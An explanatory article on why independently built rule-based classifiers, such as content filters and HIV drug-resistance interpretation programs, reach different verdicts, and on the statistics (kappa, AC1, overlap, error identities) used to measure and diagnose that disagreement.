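# Why independently built rule-based classifiers disagree on the same inputs

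## How two rule sets can reach different verdicts on the same evidence

A rule-based classifier is a computer program that assigns a verdict to an input by applying explicit conditions that people wrote. According to the textbook chapter *Rule-Based Classification*, these conditions usually take the form "IF something holds, THEN draw a conclusion." A hospital laboratory can use such a program to decide from the mutations in a patient's HIV whether a drug will still work. Police can use one to decide from a car's recorded speeds whether to ticket the driver, and a website can use one to decide whether to block a message. A classifier's rule set includes its conditions, weights and thresholds, and the logic that combines them. When several teams build classifiers for the same job, the programs can return different verdicts on the same input, a disagreement that HIV researchers call discordance.

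Some other systems learn their boundary from labelled examples, and textbooks also call these "rule-based" if the result takes the form of rules. Others are language models that receive a written policy along with the input and return a verdict on whether the input complies. People wrote the policy, but not the steps that lead from it to the verdict.

The lecture slides for *Introduction to Data Mining* (2020) distinguish mutually exclusive rules, where at most one applies to any input, from rules that overlap. They also distinguish rules that cover every possible input from rules that leave gaps. The designer has to put overlapping rules in order or let them vote, and has to add a default verdict if there are gaps.

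### Two teams and five messages

A hypothetical example shows how much room this leaves for disagreement. A messaging company gives two teams the same instruction to build a filter that flags messages asking for help making dangerous chemicals. The teams never speak to each other.

Team A writes a single rule that blocks any message containing both a chemical on the team's list and a making word (make, mix or produce), and allows all others.

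Team B's program gives a message 2 points for a chemical on its list, 2 for a making word, and 1 for a quantity of a litre or more, and it subtracts 3 for a warning word such as "never". It blocks the message if the total is 4 or more, sends it to a human reviewer if the total is 3, and allows it if the total is lower. The program also adds the sender's previous message to the text before scoring.

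Both lists contain chlorine, ammonia and bleach, but only Team A's contains lye, a caustic substance that soap makers use. Message 4 below comes from the same sender as message 3, and the other messages come from first-time senders.

| | Message | Team A | Team B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | "How do I make chlorine gas?" | block | block (2 + 2 = 4) |
| 2 | "What should I never mix with bleach?" | block | allow (2 + 2 − 3 = 1) |
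| 3 | "Where can I buy 20 litres of ammonia?" | allow | review (2 + 1 = 3) |
| 4 | "And how do I make it at home?" | allow | block (2 + 1 + 2 = 5) |
| 5 | "How do I make lye from wood ash?" | block | allow (2) |

The programs agree on one message in five, and neither has a bug.

### Seven sources of disagreement

We can find out why two programs disagree on an input by changing one part of one rule set and running the input again. The 20 litres in message 3 don't affect Team A's verdict, because its rule set has no condition about quantities. If we remove Team B's quantity condition, the score drops to 2 and both programs allow the message, so the disagreement came from a difference in which features the rule sets cover.

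Keeping the feature but changing its weight can also change the verdict. With a weight of 1 for the quantity, message 3 goes to review; with a weight of 2, the total reaches 4 and Team B's program blocks it. Moving a threshold has the same effect. Team B can't tell from the message which numbers to choose, and designers with far more data have had the same trouble. In *Genotypic Drug Resistance Interpretation Systems*, Schmidt, Walter and colleagues (2002) reviewed programs that interpret HIV resistance tests and reported that evidence on which cut-offs matter to patients was still rare. They describe one program's cut-offs as arbitrary.

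The two rule sets disagree on message 2 because they combine conditions differently. Both detect "bleach" and "mix". Team A's rule needs only those two words, while Team B's sum lets a warning word outweigh them. Team A could add an exception that allows any message with a warning word, but then two of its rules would apply to message 2 with opposite conclusions, and the team would have to state which one takes priority. In Defeasible Deontic Logic, a formal language for encoding laws, the program draws no conclusion from two conflicting rules until somebody ranks them. People who read a rule set later tend to assume a ranking themselves. Madzime and Meyer (2026) warn that a reader may mistake a specific rule for an exception to a general one when the two actually conflict.

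Even identical rules can give opposite verdicts if the method of combining them differs. Lindgren and Boström, in *Resolving Rule Conflicts with Double Induction*, work through such a case. Their rules are learned, not hand-written, from 80 labelled examples, half positive and half negative. Three rules cover a new input:

- R1 covers 12 positive and 3 negative training examples.
- R2 covers 14 positive and 3 negative.
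- R3 covers 6 positive and 27 negative.

One common method adds the counts. That gives 32 positive against 33 negative, so the verdict is negative. Another method, naive Bayes, multiplies proportions as if each rule were a separate piece of evidence:

- positive: 40/80 × 12/40 × 14/40 × 6/40 = 0.0079
- negative: 40/80 × 3/40 × 3/40 × 27/40 = 0.0019

The verdict is now positive, by about four to one. The effect also appeared in experiments. On a set of chess positions, some of them illegal, the same learned rules reached 92.20% accuracy when their counts were added and 98.02% when they were combined with naive Bayes, so the two methods must have disagreed on more than 5% of the positions.

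Message 4 looks harmless alone, and Team B's program would allow it (2 points for "make") if it did not also count the previous message. The teams disagree here about what counts as one case. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) addresses the same question for a nuclear reactor's safety program. The paper treats a whole sequence of temperature and pressure readings as one case, because the program stores values from earlier readings that affect what it does next. Two evaluators with identical rules can disagree if they divide the same stream of data into cases differently.

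Disagreement also depends on which verdicts each program can give. Team A's program can only block or allow. Without "review", Team B's program would have to block or allow message 3, so it would either agree with Team A's or contradict it. Classifiers with different sets of verdicts can't be compared until some verdicts are merged, and the choice of which to merge affects how much disagreement there seems to be. In *HIV-1 Protease and Reverse Transcriptase Mutation Patterns Responsible for Discordances Between Genotypic…*, Ravela, Betts and colleagues had to reduce one HIV program's five levels to three, and found fewer clashes between "susceptible" and "resistant" where programs used "intermediate" more.

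The teams disagree on message 5 because their lists are based on different readings of "dangerous" in the company's instruction. Team A took it to mean anything with a hazard label. Team B took it to mean anything that can poison the air people breathe, which excludes lye because it burns skin but does not poison the air. The teams cannot find out by testing which meaning the company intended.

He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025), in *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, gave five language models the same written rules, one at a time, and asked whether a chatbot's reply complied. The 56 rules came from the principles that the AI company Anthropic published for its Claude models. For 20 of them, at least one model disagreed with the others on more than half of the conversations. For the rule that a reply must "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit",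 this happened on more than 85% of conversations. The study tested language models rather than rule-based classifiers, and its measure counts a single dissent as disagreement, even when a weak model has simply made a mistake. Still, differences in interpretation seem to explain much of the disagreement, because on the five most contested rules the models generally agreed more once He and colleagues told them all how to interpret the text, for example narrowly or broadly.

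Two classifiers may also disagree because of a coding error. Suppose Team B's programmer types "more than 4" where the design has "4 or more". Message 1, with exactly 4 points, now goes to review, and the only agreement in the table disappears. Unlike the other six sources of disagreement, this one makes the program differ from its design, so Team B can find the error by checking one against the other. The programmer may not be at fault, since Littlewood and colleagues list faulty compilers and the release of the wrong version of a module among the causes of such differences.

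### What "independent" can refer to

People call classifiers independent in at least three quite different situations, and a disagreement means something different in each.

Teams A and B each wrote their own rule set for the same purpose, as do the makers of HIV resistance algorithms and companies that build content filters. Most people would call Team A's verdict on message 2 a false alarm, since it blocks somebody who wants to stay safe. They reach that judgement by reading the message with the purpose in mind. The disagreement alone shows only that the rule sets differ, which was already known.

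The company could instead give Team A's finished rule to two programmers and ask both to implement it. The rule does not specify whether "mixture" contains the making word "mix" or whether "bleached hair" mentions bleach, so the programmers may decide differently. Similar questions arise when people write programs to enforce a written speed limit or try to turn statutes into code.

Witt, Huggins and colleagues (2023), in *Encoding legislation*, asked three legally trained research assistants to independently encode the same four sections of the Australian Copyright Act. On average, the coders had 4.27% of their defined terms in common, and no two shared a rule. For one section, one coder used a single condition for "research or study" where another used eight. Much of the difference was stylistic, and when the researchers standardised names and formatting, the overlap rose to 39.62% of terms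 and 16.85% of rules. In a second week, the coders met for two hours to agree on terms before encoding other sections of the Act. The standardised overlap was then 84.86% of terms and 38.72% of rules, so most of the rules still differed despite the common vocabulary. Three coders are too few to generalise from. The figures also compare the text of the rules, not their verdicts, and two programs with no lines in common can return the same verdict on every input. For example, one coder might write "if A or B, then C" as a single rule, while another splits it into two.

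For a statute, the right answer is whatever the courts decide the text means, and they may not have decided yet. *Toward Robust Legal Text Formalization into Defeasible Deontic Logic using LLMs* (2025) points out that every encoding of a law is an interpretation, and that in some jurisdictions no true gold standard exists to check it against. Two programs can therefore disagree even when each encodes a defensible reading.

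The company could also write a specification that fixes the correct verdict for every possible message. For example, it could require the program to match a list of exact words, as whole words only and regardless of case. Littlewood and colleagues note that calling an output a failure typically requires a specification of this sort. A specification for a missile-threat program can meet that standard if it defines, for every set of radar readings, whether the program must raise the alarm. Disagreement proves an error only under such a specification, because each input then has just one correct verdict. When two programs disagree, exactly one is wrong if there are two possible labels, but both may be wrong if there are three or more.

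Both programs can agree and still be wrong, even with a perfect specification. A Portuguese translation of message 1 contains no words from either team's lists, so both programs allow it. This is a joint miss, a harmful case that every classifier in the set fails to flag, so it would never appear in a log of disagreements.

### Separate authors and independent errors

Teams A and B worked separately, but that does not determine whether their programs' errors are statistically independent. Errors are independent if knowing that one program erred on a message does not change the probability that the other erred on it. If each program errs on 10% of messages and the errors are independent, the share of messages on which both err is 1%. That share rises to 10% if they err on exactly the same messages and falls to zero if they never err on the same one.

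We should expect both programs to be wrong on more than 1% of messages, because some messages are harder than others for both teams. Suppose neither team gets the easy half of the messages wrong, and each gets a fifth of the hard half wrong. Suppose also that on any given hard message, one team's error makes the other's no more likely. Each program still errs on 10% of all messages, but both err on ½ × ⅕ × ⅕, or 2%, twice the independent figure, even though neither team copied the other. In general, when each input is as hard for one team as for the other, the joint error rate is the square of the average error rate plus the variance, across inputs, in the chance of error. It therefore exceeds the square of the average unless all inputs are equally hard.

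That reasoning assumes that teams choose their own methods. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* contrasts this with forced diversity, where a higher authority makes the teams use different programming languages or testing methods in the hope that what is hard for one method will be easy for another. If Team A's hard half were Team B's easy half, the joint error rate in the example would fall to zero. Past results give little reason to assume that a particular pair of methods comes close to this, so it has to be measured. Littlewood and colleagues conclude that separately written versions cannot be assumed to fail independently, but they also see clear evidence that several versions are more reliable than one, though experts dispute by how much.

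Separately built systems can be less independent than they appear. Schmidt and colleagues observed that many of the same experts were involved in different HIV interpretation systems, and suggested this as one reason the rules were often so similar. He and colleagues describe five language models as independently trained, but two are from the Qwen family and two are from the Gemma family.

Independent authors can also start from the same mistake. Australia's "robodebt" system automatically matched data to find people the government had supposedly overpaid in welfare. According to Witt and colleagues, legal errors in its code led the government to raise hundreds of thousands of false debts, and a class action ended in a settlement worth more than 1.8 billion dollars. A second team that independently coded the same misreading of the law would have confirmed those debts.

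## How disagreement is measured

Five hand-picked messages can show why two filters disagree, but not how often they do. To find that out, a company has to run both filters on a large sample and count the verdicts. Suppose two classifiers, A and B, check the same 1,000 chatbot outputs. Each flags 20 outputs as unsafe, and 10 of these are the same:

| | B flags | B allows | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
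| A flags | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| A allows | 10 | 970 | 980 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

The company can fill in this table without knowing which outputs are really unsafe.

### Raw agreement and agreement on flags

A and B return the same verdict on 980 outputs (10 that both flag and 970 that both allow), so their raw agreement is 98%. High raw agreement is almost guaranteed when flags are this rare. Even if A and B never flagged the same output, they would agree on 96% of the outputs.

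Two other measures leave out the outputs that both classifiers allow. Positive agreement is the share of all flags that fall on outputs both classifiers flag. Of the 40 flags that A and B raise, 20 (10 from each) fall on such outputs, so positive agreement is 2 × 10 / 40, or 0.5. Jaccard overlap is the share of flagged outputs that both classifiers flag. Of the 30 outputs that A, B or both flag, both flag 10, so the overlap is 10/30, or 0.33.

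Vanbelle, Engelhart and Blix (2025), in *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics*, show that either of these two figures determines the other, so the choice between them is mostly a matter of taste. They also mention an author who called the Jaccard overlap "the proportion of agreement", the usual name for raw agreement. If two papers use the term differently, one could report "98% agreement" and the other "33% agreement" from identical counts.

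### Agreement beyond chance

Cohen's kappa measures how far agreement exceeds what chance would produce. If A flagged 2% of outputs at random and B did the same independently, both would flag 0.02 × 0.02 = 0.04% of outputs and both would allow 0.98 × 0.98 = 96.04%. They would therefore agree on 96.08% by chance. Kappa divides the agreement above that level by the most that was possible:

kappa = (0.98 − 0.9608) / (1 − 0.9608) = 0.49

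A and B disagree on 20 inputs, about half as many as they would if each flagged inputs at random at its actual rate, which would produce about 39 disagreements.

The statistician Kilem Gwet proposed an alternative, AC1, which has the same form but a different idea of chance. Gwet assumes that classifiers guess only on some inputs, by flipping a fair coin, and that they are certain about the rest. He estimates the share of guesses from the average flagging rate, π, as 4π(1 − π). That comes to 7.84% of outputs here. Half of the guesses agree by luck, so chance agreement is only 3.92%:

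AC1 = (0.98 − 0.0392) / (1 − 0.0392) = 0.98

The next table gives all five measures for A and B, and for two variations. In the second column of figures, A and B still flag 20 outputs each, but never the same one. In the last column, flags are common. Each classifier flags 500 outputs, and 490 of these are the same, so they again disagree on 20.

| | 20 flags each, 10 shared | 20 flags each, none shared | 500 flags each, 490 shared |
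|---|---|---|---|
| Raw agreement | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.98 |
| Positive agreement | 0.50 | 0 | 0.98 |
| Jaccard overlap | 0.33 | 0 | 0.96 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.49 | −0.02 | 0.96 |
| Gwet's AC1 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.96 |

The company's choice of measure hardly matters when flags are common. When flags are rare, raw agreement and AC1 depend mostly on the 970 outputs that both classifiers allow, while the other three measures depend almost entirely on the 30 outputs that at least one classifier flags.

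Many researchers see kappa's behaviour with rare flags as a defect. *Has LLM Screening Performance Stalled in Software Engineering Systematic Reviews?* (2026), which examines language models that select studies for literature reviews, uses AC1 on the grounds that kappa overestimates chance agreement when one category is much more common than the other. According to *Multi-Label Agreement* (2026), simulations also suggest AC1 often varies less from sample to sample than kappa.

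Vach and Gerke (2023), in *Gwet's AC1 is not a substitute for Cohen's kappa*, object that the quantity Gwet subtracts as chance agreement, 2π(1 − π), is the rate at which two independent classifiers would disagree. At a fixed level of raw agreement, AC1 therefore rises and kappa falls as flags become rarer. In their example, two raters each return a positive verdict on 90% of cases and agree on 80%, the lowest agreement possible at those rates. AC1 is 0.76 and kappa is −0.11.

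The objection seems decisive for safety classifiers that rarely flag anything. Two classifiers that each flag 20 outputs in 1,000 would have an AC1 of about 0.96 even if they had no flags in common. AC1 may be acceptable for estimating how often a user would notice a difference between A and B, but raw agreement measures this more simply. Finding out whether A and B flag the same outputs as unsafe requires kappa or one of the two measures of overlap.

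Kappa must be interpreted carefully when flags are rare. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), a benchmark for violations by coding agents, compares human annotations with the verdicts of LLM judges, which are general language models prompted to assess another system's work. One judge, Gemini-3-Flash, had a kappa of 0.85 in a category about file reading, but −0.01 and −0.02 in two others. The paper attributes the negative values largely to the rarity of those violations in some tasks, because a few disagreements can then push kappa below zero.

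Rarity alone can't explain this, because A and B also rarely flag anything and their kappa is 0.49. Kappa is negative only if two classifiers share fewer flags than expected by chance. A and B would be expected to share 0.4 flags by chance, so their kappa would be negative only if they shared none. If the judge and the annotators also shared no flags, their high raw agreement is no evidence that the judge can recognise these violations.

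Kappa also depends on how common unsafe outputs are in the sample. Suppose two classifiers each catch 90% of unsafe outputs and wrongly flag 1% of safe ones, with independent errors within each group. On a test set that is half unsafe, they agree on 90% of outputs and their kappa is 0.80. In ordinary traffic with 1% unsafe outputs, the same classifiers agree on 98% of outputs, but their kappa falls to 0.42. Kappa from a test set full of attacks therefore can't be used to predict kappa after deployment.

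A sample of 1,000 may also be too small to estimate kappa precisely when few outputs have any flags. With the standard method that Vanbelle and colleagues use, the 95% confidence interval for A and B's kappa runs from about 0.30 to 0.68. They advise against the popular scale that translates kappa into words, partly because it ignores this uncertainty. On that scale a kappa of 0.49 is "moderate", and people who apply it to AC1 would call the same table "almost perfect". Vanbelle and colleagues recommend reporting several measures along with each rater's share of positive verdicts. For two classifiers, the four counts in the first table are enough to calculate everything above.

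### Ordered verdicts

Some classifiers can also return "review", which refers the output to a human. Suppose A and B still block 20 outputs each, 10 of them the same, but each now returns "review" on the 10 outputs that only the other blocks. They still disagree on the same 20 outputs, but neither now allows an output that the other blocks. Ordinary kappa treats "review" against "block" as a full disagreement and comes to 0.66.

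Weighted kappa gives less weight to smaller disagreements. With linear weights, verdicts two steps apart count as one disagreement and verdicts one step apart count as half. The 20 disagreements then add up to 10, compared with 48.7 expected by chance, so weighted kappa is 1 − 10/48.7, or 0.79. With quadratic weights, verdicts one step apart count as a quarter of a disagreement, and weighted kappa is 0.89.

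The choice of weights also changes kappa in real data. *A comprehensive guide to study the agreement and reliability* (Vanbelle, Engelhart and Blix, 2024), which covers ordinal data, discusses two experts who classified 33 recordings of fetal heart rate as normal, suspicious or pathological. The experts agreed on 23 and were one category apart on the other 10. These counts give a kappa of 0.55 without weights, 0.66 with linear weights and 0.77 with quadratic weights. The guide acknowledges that any distance between categories is arbitrary. For a content filter, the right weight for "review" depends on what a review costs and how often the reviewer corrects the classifier.

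### More than two classifiers

Suppose the company adds a third classifier, C, that also flags 20 outputs. Five are among the 10 that A and B both flag, 5 are ones A flags but B doesn't, 5 are ones B flags but A doesn't, and 5 are ones neither flags. Every pair of classifiers now shares 10 flags, so average pairwise agreement is still 98%.

Fleiss' kappa compares this average with the agreement that chance would produce if every classifier flagged at the same overall rate. The result is again 0.49. Fleiss' kappa extends Scott's pi, an older measure that makes the same assumption about flagging rates, although it is often described as extending Cohen's kappa to larger groups. Krippendorff's alpha uses almost the same definition of chance, with a correction for small samples, and differs here only in the fourth decimal place.

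Average agreement can hide one unusual classifier. Vanbelle and colleagues use a hypothetical example of five obstetricians who each assess 20 fetal heart recordings. Four of them call between 30% and 45% of the recordings abnormal, and the fifth calls 60% abnormal. Pairs agree on 73% of recordings on average, but on 88% when the fifth obstetrician is left out. Checking the figure for each pair can therefore reveal a classifier that differs from the rest.

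Some studies instead report how often the classifiers don't all agree. That share can't fall as classifiers are added, because adding C can't remove a disagreement between A and B but can create a new one. In the example, it rises from 20 outputs to 30, or from 2% to 3%. The Jaccard overlap for the whole group falls from 10/30 (0.33) to 5/35 (0.14). *Quantifying Binary Classifier Algorithms Similarity with a Consensus Agreement Approach* (Perišić, Vanbelle and Petričević, 2025) gives a similar example in which two groups of classifiers have overlaps of 25% and 20%, and the merged group has about 17%.

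Adding classifiers increases the chance of disagreement fastest on borderline inputs. If each of k classifiers independently flags an input with probability p, the chance that at least two disagree is 1 − pᵏ − (1 − p)ᵏ. When each is equally likely to flag or allow the input, that chance is 50% with two classifiers, 75% with three, 94% with five and 99.8% with ten. He et al. compared five language models and would have found less disagreement between two equally inconsistent models.

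### Errors when the truth is known

None of these measures shows which classifier is right. Suppose experts now review all 1,000 outputs and settle which are unsafe:

| | Outputs | Unsafe | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both flag | 10 | 10 | none |
| Only A flags | 10 | 8 | B misses 8, A has 2 false alarms |
| Only B flags | 10 | 3 | A misses 3, B has 7 false alarms |
| Neither flags | 970 | 5 | both miss 5 |

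A is wrong on 2 + 3 + 5 = 10 outputs, or 1%, and B is wrong on 8 + 7 + 5 = 20, or 2%. Both are wrong on 5, or 0.5%, which is their joint error rate.

These figures have a fixed relationship to the disagreement rate. With only two verdicts and one correct answer, A and B disagree exactly when one of them is wrong and the other is right. The outputs on which only A is wrong are A's errors minus the joint errors, and the same goes for B. Adding the two groups gives:

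disagreement rate = error rate of A + error rate of B − 2 × joint error rate

The disagreement rate here is 1% + 2% − 2 × 0.5% = 2%, which matches the 20 disagreements. *Estimating Accuracy from Unlabeled Data* (Platanios, Blum and Mitchell) derives the same identity in terms of agreement and extends it to any number of classifiers.

If A's and B's errors were independent, the two classifiers would both be wrong on 0.01 × 0.02 of the outputs, or 0.2 in 1,000. They are both wrong on 5, which is 25 times as many. Phi, the ordinary correlation coefficient applied to yes-or-no data, expresses this on a scale where 0 means no association:

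phi = (joint error − eA × eB) / √(eA(1 − eA) × eB(1 − eB))

where eA and eB are the two error rates. For A and B it is 0.34.

Phi can reach 1 only if the two error rates are equal, so that value is less modest than it looks. A makes half as many errors as B, so at most half of B's errors can be joint ones. If A were never wrong alone, all 10 of its errors would be joint and phi would be √(0.01 × 0.98 / (0.02 × 0.99)), or 0.70. The observed value is about half of that. For classifiers with error rates of 1% and 20%, phi could not exceed 0.20 even if the second made every error that the first did. Anyone who reports a low phi as evidence of independence should report this limit with it. The same dependence can also be expressed as the number of layers with independent errors that would match the joint miss rate of the real ones.

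McNemar's test checks whether one classifier is wrong more often than the other. It uses only the inputs that exactly one of them gets wrong. A alone is wrong on 5 inputs and B alone is wrong on 15. If the two were equally accurate, each of these 20 errors would be equally likely to be A's or B's. A split at least as uneven as 15 to 5 would then occur about 4% of the time, so there is some evidence that A is more accurate.

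The same test can show which classifier is stricter, even without the correct labels. A alone flags 10 outputs and B alone flags 10, so neither is stricter. If A alone had flagged 18 and B alone 2, the first thing to check would be whether A has a lower threshold. An even split suggests that the classifiers respond to different features, and moving one threshold would probably not make them agree. In the fetal heart recordings that Vanbelle and colleagues discuss, the second expert gave the more serious classification in all 10 disagreements. If either expert were equally likely to give the more serious classification, all 10 would go the same way only about once in 500 times, so the experts probably use different thresholds.

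### What can be inferred without the truth

Usually nobody has reviewed all 1,000 outputs, and the company knows only that A and B disagree on 2%. By the identity, the two error rates must still add up to at least 2%, so the worse classifier must be wrong on at least 1% of outputs, half the disagreement rate. The error rates can also differ by at most 2 percentage points, because A and B are either both right or both wrong wherever they agree. If the company already knows that A's error rate on this traffic is 1%, B's must be between 1% and 3%.

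The table of verdicts gives no corresponding upper limit on the errors the two classifiers share. It would be the same whether 5 or 500 of the 970 outputs that both allow were unsafe.

With three or more possible verdicts, the lower limit still holds, but the identity does not, because A and B can disagree and both be wrong. Neither applies if an ambiguous instruction allows more than one defensible verdict.

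The counts can sometimes prove that classifiers fail to meet a required standard. Corrada-Emmanuel, Parker and Bharadwaj (2024), in *A logical alarm for misaligned binary classifiers*, formalise this idea. Suppose the company requires both A and B to catch at least 95% of unsafe outputs and allow at least 99% of safe ones. It can go through every possible number of unsafe outputs:

- If there are 10 or fewer, each classifier has at least 10 false alarms, which is more than 1% of the safe outputs.
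- If there are 11 or more, two classifiers that each caught 95% of them would have to share at least 11 flags, and A and B share only 10.

So at least one classifier fails the standard, whatever the correct answers are. *No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges* (2025) applies the same reasoning to two graders' verdicts on 25 pairs of chatbot answers. The method can't identify which classifier is at fault, and *Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts and Its Role in AI Safety* (2025) acknowledges that it can't establish whether a correct set of answers exists. The absence of an alarm isn't reassuring either, because two classifiers with identical errors would never trigger one by disagreeing.

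Platanios and colleagues try to estimate each classifier's error rate from how often the classifiers disagree. If errors are independent, the rate at which two classifiers are both wrong is the product of their error rates. Three classifiers then give three equations, one for each pair, with three unknown error rates. The equations have one solution as long as every classifier is better than chance. For A, B and C, where every pair disagrees on 2% of outputs, the equations give an error rate of about 1% for each. That is right for A but only half of B's true rate, because the calculation assumes that A and B are almost never wrong together, but they share five errors.

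*Streaming algorithms for evaluating noisy judges on unlabeled data* (2023) objects to multiplying overall error rates in this way, because independence has to hold separately among positive and negative cases. Multiplying overall rates can greatly underestimate joint errors when harm is rare. Suppose 20 outputs in 1,000 are unsafe, and two classifiers each miss half of them and never raise a false alarm. Each has an overall error rate of 1%, and multiplying the two rates gives 0.1 joint errors per 1,000 outputs. But all the errors fall among the 20 unsafe outputs. Even if the misses are independent among those 20, both classifiers miss a quarter of them, or 5.

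Platanios and colleagues also have a method for dependent errors, where many combinations of error rates fit the same agreement figures. It picks the combination in which the errors are closest to independent. In tests on two real datasets, the estimates came within a few percentage points of the true accuracy. That is good for a method that uses no labels, but it wouldn't be precise enough to tell an error rate of 1% from one of 2%. Latent class models, which treat the truth as a hidden variable, have a similar problem with dependent errors.

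### Finding where classifiers disagree

Two sets of classifiers can have the same average agreement but very different patterns of verdicts. In the example with A, B and C, each of the seven possible combinations of flags (A alone, A and B, all three, and so on) occurs on 5 outputs. If instead all three flag the same 10 outputs and each flags another 10 alone, every pair still shares 10 flags and Fleiss' kappa is still 0.49. But the number of outputs flagged by at least two classifiers falls from 20 to 10. The company can see this difference by counting how often each combination of verdicts occurs, and it is sensible to do so before calculating any average.

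The next step is to find what the contested inputs have in common. *Controversy Rules* (Zeev-Ben-Mordehai, Duivesteijn and Pechenizkiy, 2018) describes a program that looks for groups of inputs that fit a short description, such as mortgage applicants under thirty with at least two children, and on which classifiers disagree unusually often. The program needs only the classifiers' verdicts and the features of each input. The experiments used classifiers trained on labelled examples, but the method works equally well for rule-based ones.

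The program scores each input by the entropy of its verdicts, which measures how evenly the classifiers split. With two possible verdicts, entropy is 0 if all the classifiers agree and 1 if they split evenly. An input that splits four classifiers three to one scores 0.81. The simplest score for a group is the average entropy of its inputs, which ranks groups with many even splits first.

A second score picks out groups of inputs on which the same classifiers disagree in the same way. It takes the entropy of the classifiers' verdicts on each input, averaged over the group, and subtracts the average entropy of each classifier's own verdicts within the group. In one toy example, four classifiers split three to one on each of three inputs, with the same classifier dissenting each time. No classifier changes its verdict, so nothing is subtracted and the score stays at 0.81. The classifiers split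 evenly on each of two other inputs, but two of them switch sides from one input to the other, which reduces the score from 1 to 0.5.

For rule-based classifiers, consistent dissent is often more useful to find than scattered disagreement. If one filter blocks every message about lye and the others allow them all, a single entry in a word list may explain all of those disagreements. Scattered disagreement is more likely to come from inputs close to several thresholds. HIV researchers have similarly searched for the mutation patterns behind conflicting verdicts. Perišić and colleagues describe another approach, training another model on the inputs that two classifiers disagree about.

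Zeev-Ben-Mordehai and colleagues ignored any group that contained less than 4% of the inputs. A and B disagree on only 2% of outputs, so they would agree on at least half of any group that met this minimum. The company would do better to lower the minimum or to search only among outputs that somebody flagged. A search through thousands of descriptions will also turn up some groups that look contentious by chance, so the company should check each finding on fresh outputs. It can then change the rule suspected of causing the disagreement and run the group again to test whether that rule is the cause.

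## Four rule sets for HIV drug resistance

HIV mutates quickly, and some mutations make it resistant to drugs. A laboratory can look for resistance by sequencing the viral genes for reverse transcriptase, the enzyme that copies the virus's genetic material, and protease, the enzyme that cuts viral proteins into working parts. The result is a list of mutations in a standard code. For example, M184V means that the virus has the amino acid valine (V) at position 184 instead of methionine (M).

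A doctor needs to know how well each drug is likely to work, and the list of mutations does not show this directly. More than 100 mutations could cause some resistance, according to Zazzi, Romano and colleagues (2003) in *Comparative evaluation of three computerized algorithms for prediction of antiretroviral susceptibility from…*, and the effect of one mutation can depend on which others are present. Several teams therefore wrote programs that take the list and return "susceptible", "intermediate" or "resistant" for each drug. These programs are rule-based classifiers in the strict sense, because experts wrote the conditions themselves after studying the published evidence.

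Four of the programs were in common use by 2002. ANRS comes from the French national AIDS research agency, Rega from the Rega Institute in Belgium, HIVdb from Stanford University, and VGI from Visible Genetics, a company in Toronto.

### If-then rules and penalty scores

ANRS, Rega and VGI consist of if-then rules. Schmidt and colleagues give the drug lamivudine as an example. Resistance is high if the virus has M184V, and intermediate if it has E44D or V118I together with mutations linked to another drug, zidovudine. Rega's rules distinguish primary mutations, one of which is usually enough to classify the virus as resistant, from secondary mutations, which do so only in combination. VGI had 85 rules. When several apply to the same virus, the program reports the most severe result.

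HIVdb instead gives each mutation a penalty for each drug, adds up the penalties and compares the total with fixed cut-offs. A total below 10 means susceptible, 10 to 14 potential low-level resistance, 15 to 29 low-level resistance, 30 to 59 intermediate resistance, and 60 or more high-level resistance. Some penalties are negative. M184V causes resistance to lamivudine but makes the virus more sensitive to zidovudine, so it lowers the zidovudine total.

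If three mutations each carry 20 points for a drug, one gives low-level resistance, two give intermediate resistance, and all three give high-level resistance. An if-then program returns "susceptible" for the same three mutations unless it has a rule that covers them.

Ravela and colleagues ran all four programs on viruses sampled from 2,045 people in northern California between 1997 and 2000 to classify resistance to 15 drugs. They ran the programs on a single Stanford platform, then checked the ANRS and VGI results with software from Visible Genetics and the Rega results with the Rega Institute's software. Coding errors are therefore an unlikely cause of the disagreements.

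One team reduced HIVdb's five levels to three by counting potential low-level resistance as "susceptible" and both low-level and intermediate resistance as "intermediate". In a separate study, Zazzi's team counted HIVdb's intermediate resistance as "resistant". A virus with a total HIVdb score of 45 is therefore "intermediate" in the first study and "resistant" in the second, although its HIVdb level is the same in both.

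Even the shared word "intermediate" has different meanings. In HIVdb it describes a degree of resistance. In VGI it means "possible resistance", which includes mutations that weaken a drug's effect in only some patients. In Rega it is closer to advice to avoid the drug while other options remain.

### How often the four programs disagreed

Each program classified the same 30,675 pairs of virus and drug. All four agreed on 66.4% of the pairs. On 29.2% they partly disagreed, with at least one program returning "intermediate" and the others either "susceptible" or "resistant". On the remaining 4.4%, or 1,356 pairs, at least one program returned "susceptible" and another "resistant". These conflicts matter most to a patient because one report recommends a drug that another rules out.

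The programs unanimously rated the virus "susceptible" in 47.5% of cases and "resistant" in 18.3%, but "intermediate" in only 0.6%.

Pairs of programs conflicted sharply on an average of 1.13% of verdicts, much less often than the group of four. The rate ranged from 0.03% for HIVdb and VGI, or about nine of 30,675 verdicts, to 2.8% for ANRS and Rega. A hospital that compared only two programs would therefore have formed a very different impression of how often programs conflict depending on which two it chose.

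The next table gives weighted kappa, which corrects for chance and counts a one-step difference as a partial disagreement.

| Pair | All drugs | Lamivudine | Stavudine | Abacavir |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ANRS and HIVdb | 0.71 | 0.97 | 0.59 | 0.33 |
| ANRS and Rega | 0.70 | 0.93 | 0.59 | 0.32 |
| ANRS and VGI | 0.81 | 0.98 | 0.83 | 0.44 |
| HIVdb and Rega | 0.78 | 0.95 | 0.67 | 0.78 |
| HIVdb and VGI | 0.82 | 0.99 | 0.73 | 0.67 |
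| Rega and VGI | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.74 | 0.64 |
| All pairs | 0.77 | 0.96 | 0.69 | 0.53 |

The form of the rules seems to have mattered less than their content. HIVdb adds up penalties and VGI applies if-then rules, yet the two had the highest overall kappa and the fewest sharp conflicts. ANRS and Rega both use if-then rules, and they had the lowest kappa and the most sharp conflicts.

Abacavir's low overall kappa of 0.53 comes mostly from ANRS. The other three programs, HIVdb, Rega and VGI, agreed with one another fairly well (0.64 to 0.78). ANRS returned "susceptible" in all 184 sharp conflicts over abacavir.

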